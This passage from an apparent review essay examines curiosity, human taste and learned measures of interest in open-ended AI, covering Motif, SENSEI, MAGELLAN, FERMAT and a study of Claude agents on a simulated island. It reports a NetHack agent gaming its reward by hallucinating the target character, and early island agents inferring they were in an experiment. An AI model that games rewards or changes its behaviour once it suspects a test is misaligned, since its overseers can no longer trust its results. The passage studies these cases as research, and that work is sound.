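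Using several judges could help with both conservatism and sameness. Suppose each of five judges wrongly rejects a valuable idea 30% of the time, and the system keeps anything that at least one of them likes. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject the idea 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, they will still reject it 30% of the time. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if the models share much of their training.

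Accepting an idea whenever at least one judge likes it also lets in more dull ideas. If each judge wrongly accepts 10% of dull ideas, five independent judges will let through 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Several judges are therefore most useful when trying out an idea takes little computing. If each attempt takes weeks of computing, the system may have to accept a greater risk of missing something good.

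### Results that nobody can understand

Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for keeping open-ended systems tied to people. The first is usefulness. Without human interests to greatly narrow its search, a system exploring all of mathematics or all possible proteins could spend its time on obscure theorems and useless molecules.

The second is safety, because people cannot supervise a system properly if they do not understand the significance of what it produces. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, such a system would also stop being open-ended for people, because they could no longer learn from its results. Hughes and colleagues compare this to someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles who forgets what a derivative is and then struggles to follow an article about the chain rule in calculus. A machine with a better memory might still find its own results novel and learnable long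 after people could no longer follow them.

This is a strong reason to want results that people can understand, but people can understand a result that doesn't appeal to their taste. Go players learned from moves they would not have chosen. People can also value something they do not fully understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still cannot fully explain how they work. A system could therefore explore ideas that seem unappealing at first and explain or test them afterwards. Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems to teach their human observers and developing better ways to interpret what the systems have learned.

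Exploration can itself do harm, which explaining the result afterwards does not prevent. Hughes and colleagues call open-ended search an aggressive form of exploration and consider it more dangerous when the system acts immediately on what it finds. Human taste is a poor safety check. People are fascinated by poisons and explosives, so a system that followed their interests might pursue both. It might also neglect dull work that keeps people safe, such as testing backup systems. Developers need a separate check for harm, whatever measure of interest they use.

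Such checks can also restrict discovery. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman whose title refers to "tensions between control and creativity" in open-ended AI. A developer who approves only familiar actions makes a system easier to control, but also makes surprising discoveries less likely. Hughes and colleagues consider directing a system effectively while keeping it open-ended an unsolved problem. Developers can ease the tension by restricting what a system may do more tightly than what it may propose. For example, a chemistry program could suggest any molecule but need permission to make one.

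### Whose taste?

People's tastes differ more than the phrase "human taste" suggests. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, 25 people rated each item, and they often disagreed about which of two responses was better. All the requests in the study were in English, so it provides little evidence about how tastes differ between languages.

Taste also changes over time. Many seventeenth-century European travellers described the Alps as ugly and frightening, while nineteenth-century travellers went there for the view. A judge trained on the earlier writing would have steered a painter away from mountains. One trained on both would weight the two opinions according to how much text survives from each period, but the amount of text is no reason to prefer either opinion.

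Human feedback makes this choice more visible, because developers have to decide whom to ask. If they ask only people like themselves, the judge will learn the tastes of a small group. They could instead train a separate judge for each group and keep anything that at least one group values, but averaging within a group can hide the tastes of its minorities. Jiang and colleagues note that many attempts to represent varied preferences rely on fixed categories such as demographics, personality or culture. They argue that a system has to learn from individuals to serve them without stereotyping.

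## Can human taste and intrinsic motivation be combined, or the measure itself be learned?

A score for human taste usually leaves out what the agent has already learned, and a curiosity formula leaves out which differences matter to people. Some systems therefore use a language model to estimate what people would find interesting, and the agent's own experience to decide when it should move on. Others use a language model's knowledge to help measure the agent's progress or surprise. Researchers have also built a program that searches for the measure of interest itself.

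### A reward learned from a language model's preferences

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects. On 10–20% of screens, the game displays a short message about an event, such as a door opening. Klissarov and colleagues took 500,000 pairs of screens from recorded games and prompted Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, to choose the better message in each pair, or neither.

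They then trained a small neural network to give each message m a value v(m) that agrees with these choices. According to the network, the probability that message a is better than message b is

P = exp v(a) / (exp v(a) + exp v(b))

If "You find a hidden door" has a value of 2 and "It's solid stone" has a value of 0, the probability P that the first is chosen over the second is 0.88. The training error is −log P for the message that Llama 2 chose, so training raises that message's value relative to the other's. When Llama 2 chose neither, training moves the two values closer together.

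While the agent plays, its reward for a message is

r = v(m) / N(m)³ if v(m) ≥ ε; otherwise 0

N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and ε is a threshold that removes roughly the lower half of the values. A message that gives a reward of 2 the first time gives 0.25 the second time and 0.07 the third. This decline is habituation rather than artificial boredom, and the reward returns to its full value in the next game.

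Klissarov and colleagues compared training on Motif's reward with training on the game score alone, and on the score plus random network distillation, which added little. An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. In two other tasks, the agent received the outside reward only when it reached the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone, or with random network distillation added, never succeeded. Agents trained on Motif's reward made significant progress on both tasks, even without the outside reward.

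The result on the game score is less surprising given that the prompt told Llama 2 to prefer killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs, all of which raise the score. A prompt without these hints still worked well, but not as well. The recorded games also came from agents trained to raise the score, although removing the higher-scoring games made little difference until only tens of thousands of pairs were left.

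However, Motif's reward led to different behaviour from the score. In 99% of games, agents trained on the score killed the pet that accompanies the player, because this earns points. Agents trained only on Motif's reward killed it in 33% of games, with large differences between runs.

Combining the two rewards had a strange effect in a task where the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mould and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. If a nearby monster then looked like the oracle, the program recorded a success.

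An agent trained only on the outside reward never discovered this trick. Klissarov and colleagues think that Motif's reward, which was harmless by itself, gave the agent the survival skills it needed to exploit the outside reward. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle.

### Adding a reward for uncertainty

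Motif needs a game with text descriptions of its events. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) used images instead in *SENSEI*. They first collected images with Plan2Explore, an earlier method that rewards an agent for disagreement among several world models. They then had GPT-4 choose the more interesting image in each of many pairs and, much as in Motif, trained a network on these choices to score images.

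SENSEI's agent also trains a world model that predicts these scores. It can therefore estimate how interesting an imagined situation would be without having an image of it. While exploring, it receives the reward

r = r_taste + β r_dis

Here r_taste is the predicted interest score and r_dis is the disagreement among the models' predictions of what will happen next. The weight β is small while r_taste is below a threshold and larger once r_taste reaches it. The threshold moves with the agent's recent scores.

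As a made-up example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and β is either 0.1 or 1. An empty corner with an interest score of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29. A familiar action next to a key, with an interest score of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.1, gives 0.9. An untried action there, with the same interest score and a disagreement of 0.6, gives 1.4. The agent therefore goes to the key first and then tries new things with it.

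Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI in two small dungeons based on NetHack and in Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, blocks and buttons. In one dungeon, the agent had to find a key to a locked room, and in the other, a key to a chest. The agents explored without any task reward. In the dungeons, SENSEI picked up keys, opened doors and completed the tasks more often than Plan2Explore did. At the desk, it touched most objects more often than either Plan2Explore or random network distillation. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, and random network distillation mostly moved it around the centre of the image, where it hit buttons.

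Counting contacts with objects favours SENSEI, because GPT-4 is likely to find a robot holding a block more interesting than one touching nothing. The desk results also come from only three runs. Stronger evidence comes from a second stage, in which new agents learned the dungeon tasks using the world models from the first stage. Agents that started with SENSEI's world model learned faster than those that started with Plan2Explore's or with none. Plan2Explore's model did not consistently help compared with starting with none.

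### Estimating progress on untried goals

Measuring learning progress takes many test episodes when there are many goals. If a curriculum has 25,000 goals and tests the agent once on each after every 1,000 training episodes, it runs 25 test episodes for every training episode. It could instead use only the results of the training episodes, but then it would have no data on a goal the agent has never tried, even if the agent has mastered a hundred similar ones.

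Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, addressed this by having a language model learn to predict the agent's success. The model reads a goal g and estimates the probability C(g) that the agent will achieve it. It trains on the outcomes of recent attempts, and because it represents similar goals in similar ways, an attempt at one goal also changes its estimates for others. Estimated learning progress is the distance between the current estimate and the one from an earlier copy of the model:

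LP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

Suppose an agent has recently learned to grow carrots and has never tried to grow tomatoes. If the estimate for tomatoes has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 along with the estimate for carrots, the learning progress for tomatoes is 0.3, and the curriculum will start assigning them. The curriculum picks some goals at random, a share that falls from 100% to 20% during training, and picks the rest in proportion to their estimated progress.

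Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects and uses them to grow plants and animals. Eighty percent of the goals are impossible with the objects provided, and only 0.1% involve growing a carnivore. They considered four standard ways to estimate progress. Two use separate tests, either on every goal or on samples from expert-defined groups of goals. The other two use only the results of practice, either for each goal or for each group.

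The separate tests needed too much compute for full training runs, so Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN only with the two practice-based methods and random choice. The agents trained for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals. MAGELLAN was the only method without groups of goals defined by experts to reach a 90% success rate on every type of goal. The method with expert groups learned faster, but it had a large advantage because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which it could easily avoid.

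Gaven and colleagues also tested the estimates on goals that the agents had not practised. These are the average errors in the estimated success rate:

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

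The method with separate records assumes a success rate of zero for any goal without a record. That assumption was correct for carnivores only because the method's agents never learned to grow them.

When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals partway through training, MAGELLAN adapted well if the agent was already making progress on similar goals. If the agent was not making progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from, and the method with expert groups found new learnable goals sooner.

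MAGELLAN uses a language model to predict learning progress from the similarity between goals, but it doesn't assess whether a goal is worth achieving. If the agent is improving at arranging silverware, MAGELLAN will predict progress on silverware arrangements the agent has never tried. OMNI uses a language model to filter for interesting tasks, but it has to test the agent on every task to measure learning progress. A curriculum could use MAGELLAN's estimates and then apply OMNI's filter.

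### Searching for the measure itself

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) treats the measure of interest as something to discover. Its program, FERMAT, builds mathematical theories by applying fixed rules to a few starting concepts. For example, repeatedly adding one gives addition, repeated addition gives multiplication, and multiplying a number by itself gives squares. Other rules produce conjectures, which an automatic theorem prover tries to prove or refute.

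Most of the concepts these rules can produce are useless, so FERMAT needs a measure that scores each concept by its place in the theory built so far. FERMAT uses the scores to pick promising concepts, tries some of the steps that could follow, and favours steps whose results also score highly.

In this experiment, the measure is a short computer program written by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. An outer search scores each program by running FERMAT with it for 60 seconds at a time and counting how many items on a list of known mathematics FERMAT reaches. The language model then writes new programs based on the most successful ones. An earlier method, FunSearch, works the same way. Tsoukalas and colleagues' version, EvoAbstract, also saves useful pieces of code from good programs in a library for later programs to use.

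One of the best programs gives a concept the score

1.3 × (0.2 influence + 0.15 depth + 0.15 connectivity + 0.1 age + 0.1 inputs + 0.1 proof + 0.1 uniqueness + 0.1 complexity + 0.05 example balance + 0.05 rule variety)

Influence is the number of concepts and conjectures that a concept came from or led to, divided by one more than the total number in the theory. Suppose addition came from 2 others and led to 18, and the theory contains 39 concepts and conjectures. Its influence is 20/40 = 0.5, which adds 1.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.13 to its score. Rule variety is the number of different rules used to build the concept, divided by one more than the number of steps. Three steps that each use a different rule give 3/4, and three that all use the same rule give 1/4.

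The names of these quantities can be misleading. Uniqueness, for example, measures only how many examples of a concept FERMAT has recorded. The program counts the examples that are not also counterexamples and divides by one more than the total number of examples. Since nothing can be both an example and a counterexample, a concept with n different examples always gets n/(n + 1).

Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the learned measures with hand-written ones from HR, a theory-forming program from 2000. They also had GPT-4o write 64 measures without search. The table gives the average number of listed items found per run from three starting points, the last of which is a finite field, a number system with 27 elements.

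| Measure | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best hand-written measure (fewest construction steps) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Equal mix of hand-written measures | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

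The learned measures did much better than the hand-written ones in two of the three cases. GPT-4o's measures were on average hardly better than random choice, even though its prompt asked for qualities mathematicians would find interesting.

The outer score still depends on human mathematics. The number theory list contains 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook, and the finite field list contains 67. The search therefore finds measures that lead towards mathematics people already value. It would not reward a measure for leading to an important new theory.

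Tsoukalas and colleagues also used the same lists to search for measures and to evaluate them, so a measure could do well because it fits the textbook's selection without being a good guide to mathematics in general. They could test this by learning a measure from some branches of mathematics and trying it on another.

Even the best measures had obvious faults. They scored equality too highly, which led FERMAT to produce many redundant or empty statements. FERMAT also found few of the listed conjectures. By the time it discovered prime numbers, its theory was so large that it rarely did anything useful with them.

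### Rewarding changes in a model's beliefs

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a program that looks for surprising patterns in real datasets. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and the program tests it by analysing the data. The reward is based on Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a result changes beliefs. This is close to information gain, except that the beliefs come from a language model trained on human writing.

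To measure a belief, the program prompts the language model with the same question many times and averages the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average for "sleep predicts exam scores in this dataset" is 0.8 before the analysis and 0.3 afterwards, the belief has shifted by 0.5. The reward is 1 if a result counts as shifting the belief and 0 otherwise. A tree search then devotes more of its budget to the lines of inquiry that have produced surprises.

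A surprising result may be a fluke. If a program tests 1,000 false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of appearing true, about 50 will appear true, and many of these will be surprising. A program that searches for surprises will therefore tend to collect such errors unless it checks its results on new data.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) identifies another problem with the original program, which compares each result with the language model's initial beliefs even after many experiments. If one analysis shows that sleep does not predict exam scores, similar hypotheses about naps and bedtimes may each still earn the full reward, although the first result has made them less surprising. The study checked this problem with human experts in neuroscience and social science. The original program therefore lacks predictions that improve with what the agent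 observes, which Amayuelas and colleagues consider essential to curiosity.

The proposed remedy updates the language model's beliefs with evidence from earlier hypotheses before measuring the next surprise, and favours more varied hypotheses. Across five fields, this increased total surprise, measured against the updated beliefs, by an average of 31%. But the new search is designed to find this kind of surprise, so the increase does not show that its discoveries are more valuable to scientists.

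### Where the human signal enters

These systems use human judgement and knowledge at different points, and they allow different things to change as the agent learns:

| System | Source of the human signal | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Llama 2's choices between messages | The value of each message | How often a message has appeared in the current game |
| SENSEI | GPT-4's choices between images | The network that scores images | Disagreement among the world models |
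| MAGELLAN | A language model's knowledge of which goals are similar | The goals, except where researchers replace them | Estimated success and progress |
| EvoAbstract | A list of known mathematics and a language model that writes programs | The list | The measure, from one round of search to the next |
| AutoDiscovery | A language model's initial beliefs | Those beliefs, in the original version | The beliefs, in the later version |

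In Motif and SENSEI, the agent's experience changes how much reward it gets, but the measure of human taste stays fixed. If an agent reaches situations unlike any in the data that the language model judged, the scoring network could score them wrongly, and nobody would correct it. Sancaktar and colleagues found that SENSEI partly reinforces tendencies already present in its first set of images. They suggest having GPT-4 judge new images from SENSEI's own exploration, which might allow more complex behaviour to develop with each round.

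EvoAbstract can change its measure much more freely, but only to reach the same list more efficiently. Updating the list as FERMAT made discoveries would require a person or another measure to determine which discoveries belonged on it.

### Removing one part at a time

Ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system, show that Motif needs both its parts. Without the division by N³, it failed to raise the game score. Llama 2's preferences encouraged the agent to interact with armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack, and the agent kept seeking them out even though this version of the game gave it no way to use them. Klissarov and colleagues also tried giving every message the same value while keeping the counts, so the agent sought variety without any taste. That agent was not competitive with Motif.

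SENSEI without its reward for disagreement often picked up the key but then failed to explore enough to find the door. In the other dungeon, it carried the key to the chest and stayed there. Standing beside the chest with a key earned a high interest score at every step, while opening the chest ended the episode. Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement but not taste, interacted less with the keys, doors and chests.

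Both failures without the intrinsic part happened because the agent could keep collecting the same reward. Motif prevented this with a simple count, so these experiments don't show that a combined system needs a more sophisticated measure of learning. Replacing SENSEI's disagreement reward with a count of similar images would help show whether it does.

In an ablation of MAGELLAN, Gaven and colleagues got poor results when they kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top of it. Before training, the model's internal representation did not visibly separate the different types of goal. Afterwards, it grouped similar goals together and kept most of the impossible ones apart. Much of the useful knowledge of similarity therefore came from the agent's own successes and failures rather than the model's existing knowledge. Comparing the model with one of the same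 size that had not been pretrained on human text would show how much the text contributed.

In the mathematics experiment, most of the improvement came from the search. FunSearch, which is EvoAbstract without its library of reusable code, did slightly better than EvoAbstract from two of the three starting points. EvoAbstract was ahead only when it started from basic arithmetic, by 1.6 items, and its results there had a standard deviation of 10.5 across four runs. From the other two starting points, the library sped up early improvement, but later programs kept reusing the same code and progress slowed.

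## Are language-model agents curious or bored when nobody sets them a task?

Researchers built a reason to explore into SENSEI and MAGELLAN, but most language-model agents have none. These agents consist of a language model, some tools such as a command line, and a program that adds the result of each action to the model's prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that they are not curious and explore stochastically, trying different things because the model's output is partly random or because its prompt has changed.

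### Five conditions for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues start from the fact that a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The model is a function that turns a text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of one. A program can sample from those probabilities more randomly, search through several continuations, or add documents to the prompt, all without changing the function. They call this interaction-level exploration and contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which the system updates whatever it uses to predict its environment, which could be the weights or a list of written hypotheses.

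From older research on artificial curiosity, they derive five conditions:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. These predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once.
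5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject that somebody else has chosen. Only open-ended curiosity requires the fifth.

Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating a new material. Suppose one hypothesis is that the material softens at 300°C and another is that it softens at 500°C. Heating it to 200°C would be pointless, because it would stay hard under both hypotheses. A curious agent would heat it to 400°C, drop one of the hypotheses, and use the result to plan its next experiment. An agent that picks temperatures at random might also try 400°C and learn just as much, but it would not have picked that temperature for what it could learn.

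Some of this is a proposal about how to use the word "curious". A person with severe amnesia might spend an hour working out how a lock opens and forget it all by the next day. They would fail the fourth condition, but most people would still call them curious. The condition makes more sense for an open-ended system, which has to build on its earlier discoveries.

Amayuelas and colleagues are also more cautious than their slogan about what happens inside a neural network. When nobody can inspect the relevant computation, they conclude only that researchers have not demonstrated curiosity. They propose behavioural tests for these cases. For the third condition, for example, researchers would offer an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one.

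### Bonuses for unusual text

Some methods for training language models already use the name. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which Runpeng Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives a model a bonus for the perplexity of its own responses. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. For a response of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens))

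A response's perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token in it a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gave every token a probability of 1/10.

The part in brackets is the average surprisal, so the bonus resembles the prediction-error rewards that agents use in video games, except that here the model predicts its own tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in reinforcement-learning terms, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. Once the model has chosen a token, the next state is certain, so its surprisal is −log 1 = 0. The only randomness is in the model's choice, so a perplexity bonus rewards a model for writing something it was unlikely to write, whether or not anything unexpected happened as a result.

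Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that such bonuses have the wrong target and fail the first condition. They accept that varied output is useful, because it broadens a search and can help when training stalls. But an unusual wrong proof earns the same bonus as an unusual correct one, unless there is a separate reward for correctness. A model could also keep earning the bonus for gibberish. If it learned to pick each token at random from 26 letters, its perplexity would stay at 26 however long it trained.

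### Does learning from a prompt count?

In-context learning, in which a model improves by using information in its prompt, seems to contradict the claim that these agents do not adapt. If a prompt contains the results of twenty experiments, a good model will predict the twenty-first better than it predicted the first. It does this without changing its weights, just as a statistician makes better predictions with more data while still applying Bayes' rule.

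Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this and grant that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions, so fixed weights settle less of the argument than they first seem to. The remaining disagreement is about the third and fourth conditions. A model that learns from its prompt does not automatically choose actions that teach it more, and it loses what it has learned when the observations leave its context window.

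Elmoznino and colleagues studied whether in-context learning could at least support the third condition. In their set-up, one network learns in context to predict an environment, and a second, the policy, chooses actions. A program calculates the policy's reward from the first network's predictions. Ideally, that reward would equal information gain.

They prove that no reward a program can calculate from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities has an average equal to the information gain in every environment. This holds even if the program can use predictions made with part of the record hidden. For any such reward, the proof constructs two environments in which the reward has the same average but the information gain differs, so the reward must be wrong in at least one of them. The theorem doesn't establish how large the error is, and a slightly wrong reward can still produce good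 exploration.

Of the rewards that a program can calculate this way, Elmoznino and colleagues consider the best to be their substitute for learning progress, which hides one observation from the predictor. They show that its average has three parts:

average reward = information gain + dependence of the next state on this one − information that later observations do not reveal

The second part is the bias that rewards an agent for watching a moving ball whose behaviour it already understands. This bias disappears if an action's result does not depend on the current state, as in a series of separate laboratory experiments. The third part shrinks toward zero as the episode gets longer.

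The coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed is an environment of this kind. The first flip has an information gain of 0.31 bits. If the agent flips the coin only once more, the average reward for the first flip is 0.07 bits. With three more flips it is 0.20 bits, and with ten more it is 0.31. The reward is too low in short episodes because it counts only knowledge that improves later predictions, and few remain. Learning progress averages 0.36 bits, slightly more than the information gain. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in such environments the two rewards always lie on either side of the information gain, or equal it.

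They tested both rewards in three environments. In one, an agent measured an unknown function at points it chose on a square, where some tiles gave much noisier measurements than others. An agent trained on surprisal concentrated on the noisy tiles and learned less about the function than one that measured at random. Agents trained on either of the other rewards did as well as one trained directly on how accurately it could reconstruct the function. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, surprisal worked about as well as the other rewards until the researchers made the feedback unreliable for guesses that included a certain colour. It then did worse than random guessing, while the other two still worked well. The third environment, a game of stones and potions, gave a similar result.

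The researchers trained small networks as the predictors for each environment. Elmoznino and colleagues note that large foundation models are often poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities do not match how often things happen. The researchers also had to train the policy separately to pursue the reward. In-context learning can help measure what an agent has learned, at least in a restricted class of environments, but these experiments are not evidence that an ordinary language model pursues information by itself.

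### A system that tests its own theories

A language model can still be part of a curious system. In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) built one from three parts and tested it in a text game where water makes plants grow and plants feed animals. They gave it no task to complete.

The first part, the Statistician, is a language model that predicts the result of each action. Its prompt includes a list of hypotheses about the game in plain English, such as what a seed needs to grow. The second part, the Scientist, is another copy of the language model that rewrites the hypotheses to fit recent events. The third part, the Experimenter, is a small neural network that plays the game and earns a reward for finding events that the Statistician predicts badly.

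To compare two lists of hypotheses, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the Statistician gave to recent events. If a new list raises the total from −100 to −98, it always replaces the old one. If the total falls to −102, the new list replaces the old one with probability e⁻², or about 14%, so the search can sometimes get out of a dead end. The language model's weights never change, only the list improves, and people can read it.

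Levy and colleagues also tried fixed ways of collecting events. Random play led to the worst predictions about growing things because it rarely grew any. Always playing for the hardest events did not work well either. A hand-written progression from easy to hard events did about as well as collecting the exact mixture of events in the test.

They compared prediction error with learning progress as the Experimenter's reward. Their version of learning progress is

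r = |log p(event | new hypotheses) − log p(event | old hypotheses)|

According to Amayuelas and colleagues, prediction error worked best, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. Judging by the formula, one reason may be that the learning-progress reward is zero for every event when the Scientist fails to find an acceptable new list, because the old and new hypotheses are then the same. Prediction error would still direct the Experimenter towards whatever the Statistician gets wrong.

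The result doesn't count against learning progress in general. As Levy and colleagues describe the game, growing things does not depend on chance, so the game has little noise that could trap an agent that seeks surprise. Surprisal also did well in Mastermind when the feedback was reliable. A fairer test of the two rewards would add a randomly behaving object to the game.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that WorldLLM meets their first four conditions. They also mention SENSEI and AutoDiscovery as systems whose next action depends on what they expect to learn. That description is generous to AutoDiscovery, whose original version measures every surprise against beliefs that never change. None of the three fully meets the fifth condition, because people chose the game, the measure of interest or the datasets. In WorldLLM, the curiosity also belongs to the whole system, since the small network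 seeks out surprises and the language model only predicts and proposes hypotheses.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied what a language-model agent does with no reward, goal or score. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. A file in its workspace described it as naturally curious and included the sentence "You get bored easily."

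Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours alone on separate copies of the same island. Every hour, a program put the objects back in their original places and cleared the model's context, but kept the agent's notes. Whenever the agent stopped, the program sent a message asking it to continue with whatever it wanted to do.

The agents stacked towers, climbed hills, went bowling with the rock, and laid out pictures in cubes. Some of what they did looked like research. One agent noticed that a cube flew unusually high when thrown during a jump. It proposed that the cube inherits the thrower's speed, predicted that a throw while falling would go lower than usual, and confirmed this by trying it. Another claim, that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, was wrong because the simulator has no air.

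The falling throw nearly meets the third condition, since the agent chose an action to test an explanation. But Cloos and colleagues picked this episode from about 390 hours of recordings. They did not measure how often the agents predicted a result before acting, or whether the agents generally preferred informative actions.

The study gives more evidence on the fifth condition. Nobody told the agents to investigate throwing, and six of them discovered the trick of throwing during a jump, which the researchers did not know their simulator allowed. Still, the agents had instructions not to waste time in an endless loop of replies, so they were not free of all direction. In early trials, before the researchers isolated them properly, some agents worked out that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing.

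### Useful notes and false beliefs

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four goals, one hour each, and compared their results with those of 13 new agents with blank notes. The first goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the 13 new ones. Twelve cubes are only enough for two towers, so building a third requires discovering that the rock produces more cubes when it hits something hard enough. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time.

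Experienced agents also placed an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, the island's highest point, while new agents placed 3.5. Only three experienced agents failed to throw a block onto it from the ground, compared with more than half of the new agents. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

The model's weights were the same in both groups, so the difference had to come from the notes. To confirm this, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of a technique from an agent's notes and ran the agent five times on each goal. Without its notes on making cubes from the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores did not change. Without its notes on throwing during a jump, another agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying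 them up.

These deletions resemble the test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose for the fourth condition, which is to clear an agent's context and then compare the agent with and without its stored memory. The island study measured task success rather than prediction accuracy, but it shows that useful knowledge outlasted the context window. The researchers chose which agents to edit, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

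Some notes made the agents perform worse. One agent had recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this false note made its towers taller. Another agent tried jumping, saw almost no movement, and marked as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing. It never stood on a raised platform in 30 hours, although agents on identical islands regularly jumped onto them. Because it believed jumping was useless, it had no reason to collect the evidence that would have corrected it. An agent that acted to improve its predictions would have more reason to retest such a belief, unless it was completely certain.

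The comparison shows that experience on the island was useful, but not that curiosity made it useful. Cloos and colleagues did not include agents that spent 30 hours working through a list of assigned activities or acting partly at random, and such agents might also have found out about the rock.

### Ignoring the answer

Agents with a set task often seem much less curious. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied what they call environmental curiosity in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They define it as the ability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant. They took three collections of test problems and put the complete solution to each problem where the agent was likely to see it. In two collections, the solution was in a file named "solution" in the agent's working folder. In the third, a help page listed a command and explained that it returned the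 complete solution.

They then counted how often an agent saw the solution and how often it did anything with it. Opening the file was enough to count. These are the ranges across three models from 2025:

| Type of problem | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used or opened the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
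| Everyday tasks in apps (AppWorld) | over 90% | at most 6% |

The most extreme case was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in AppWorld. It saw the help page in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

These counts cannot rule out that an agent might leave a solution alone because using it looks like cheating or because it suspects a trap. But such caution would have to be strong enough to stop the agent from even opening the file. The effect of reasoning also suggests that many agents failed to take the file into account. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used or opened a solution it had seen 18% of the time with low reasoning effort and 46% with high effort.

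Giving agents a special tool for editing files helped them repair more software but made them less likely to look at a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool go straight to editing, as they learned to do in training, instead of examining their surroundings first. Instructions to explore before acting also raised success on the original problems, where nobody had planted a solution, by an average of about 2.6 percentage points.

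Engländer and colleagues measured what agents did, not what they predicted. An agent could learn from a help page that a command exists and still not use it. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore go further than the data when they cite this study as evidence that agents with tools do not measurably improve their predictions from what they observe.

One of the new agents on the island behaved differently. After building two towers, it concluded that this was the maximum and started trying other things. It then noticed a new cube, guessed that the rock had produced it, and threw the rock hard to see whether more would appear. It ended up with five towers. The agent made this discovery while it believed its task was finished, which fits the idea that pursuing a goal makes agents less likely to investigate. But this is only one case, and the agent used a newer model with instructions describing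 it as curious. Researchers could test the idea by presenting the same model with the same unexpected object, with and without a goal.

### Boredom as an instruction, a reward and a feeling

The line about getting bored easily was an instruction, and it seems to have made little difference. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file that contained it and with much shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five runs could easily miss a moderate effect, and the range was limited to a fixed list of activities the researchers had drawn up. They also changed two things at once, so a difference would have been hard to interpret.

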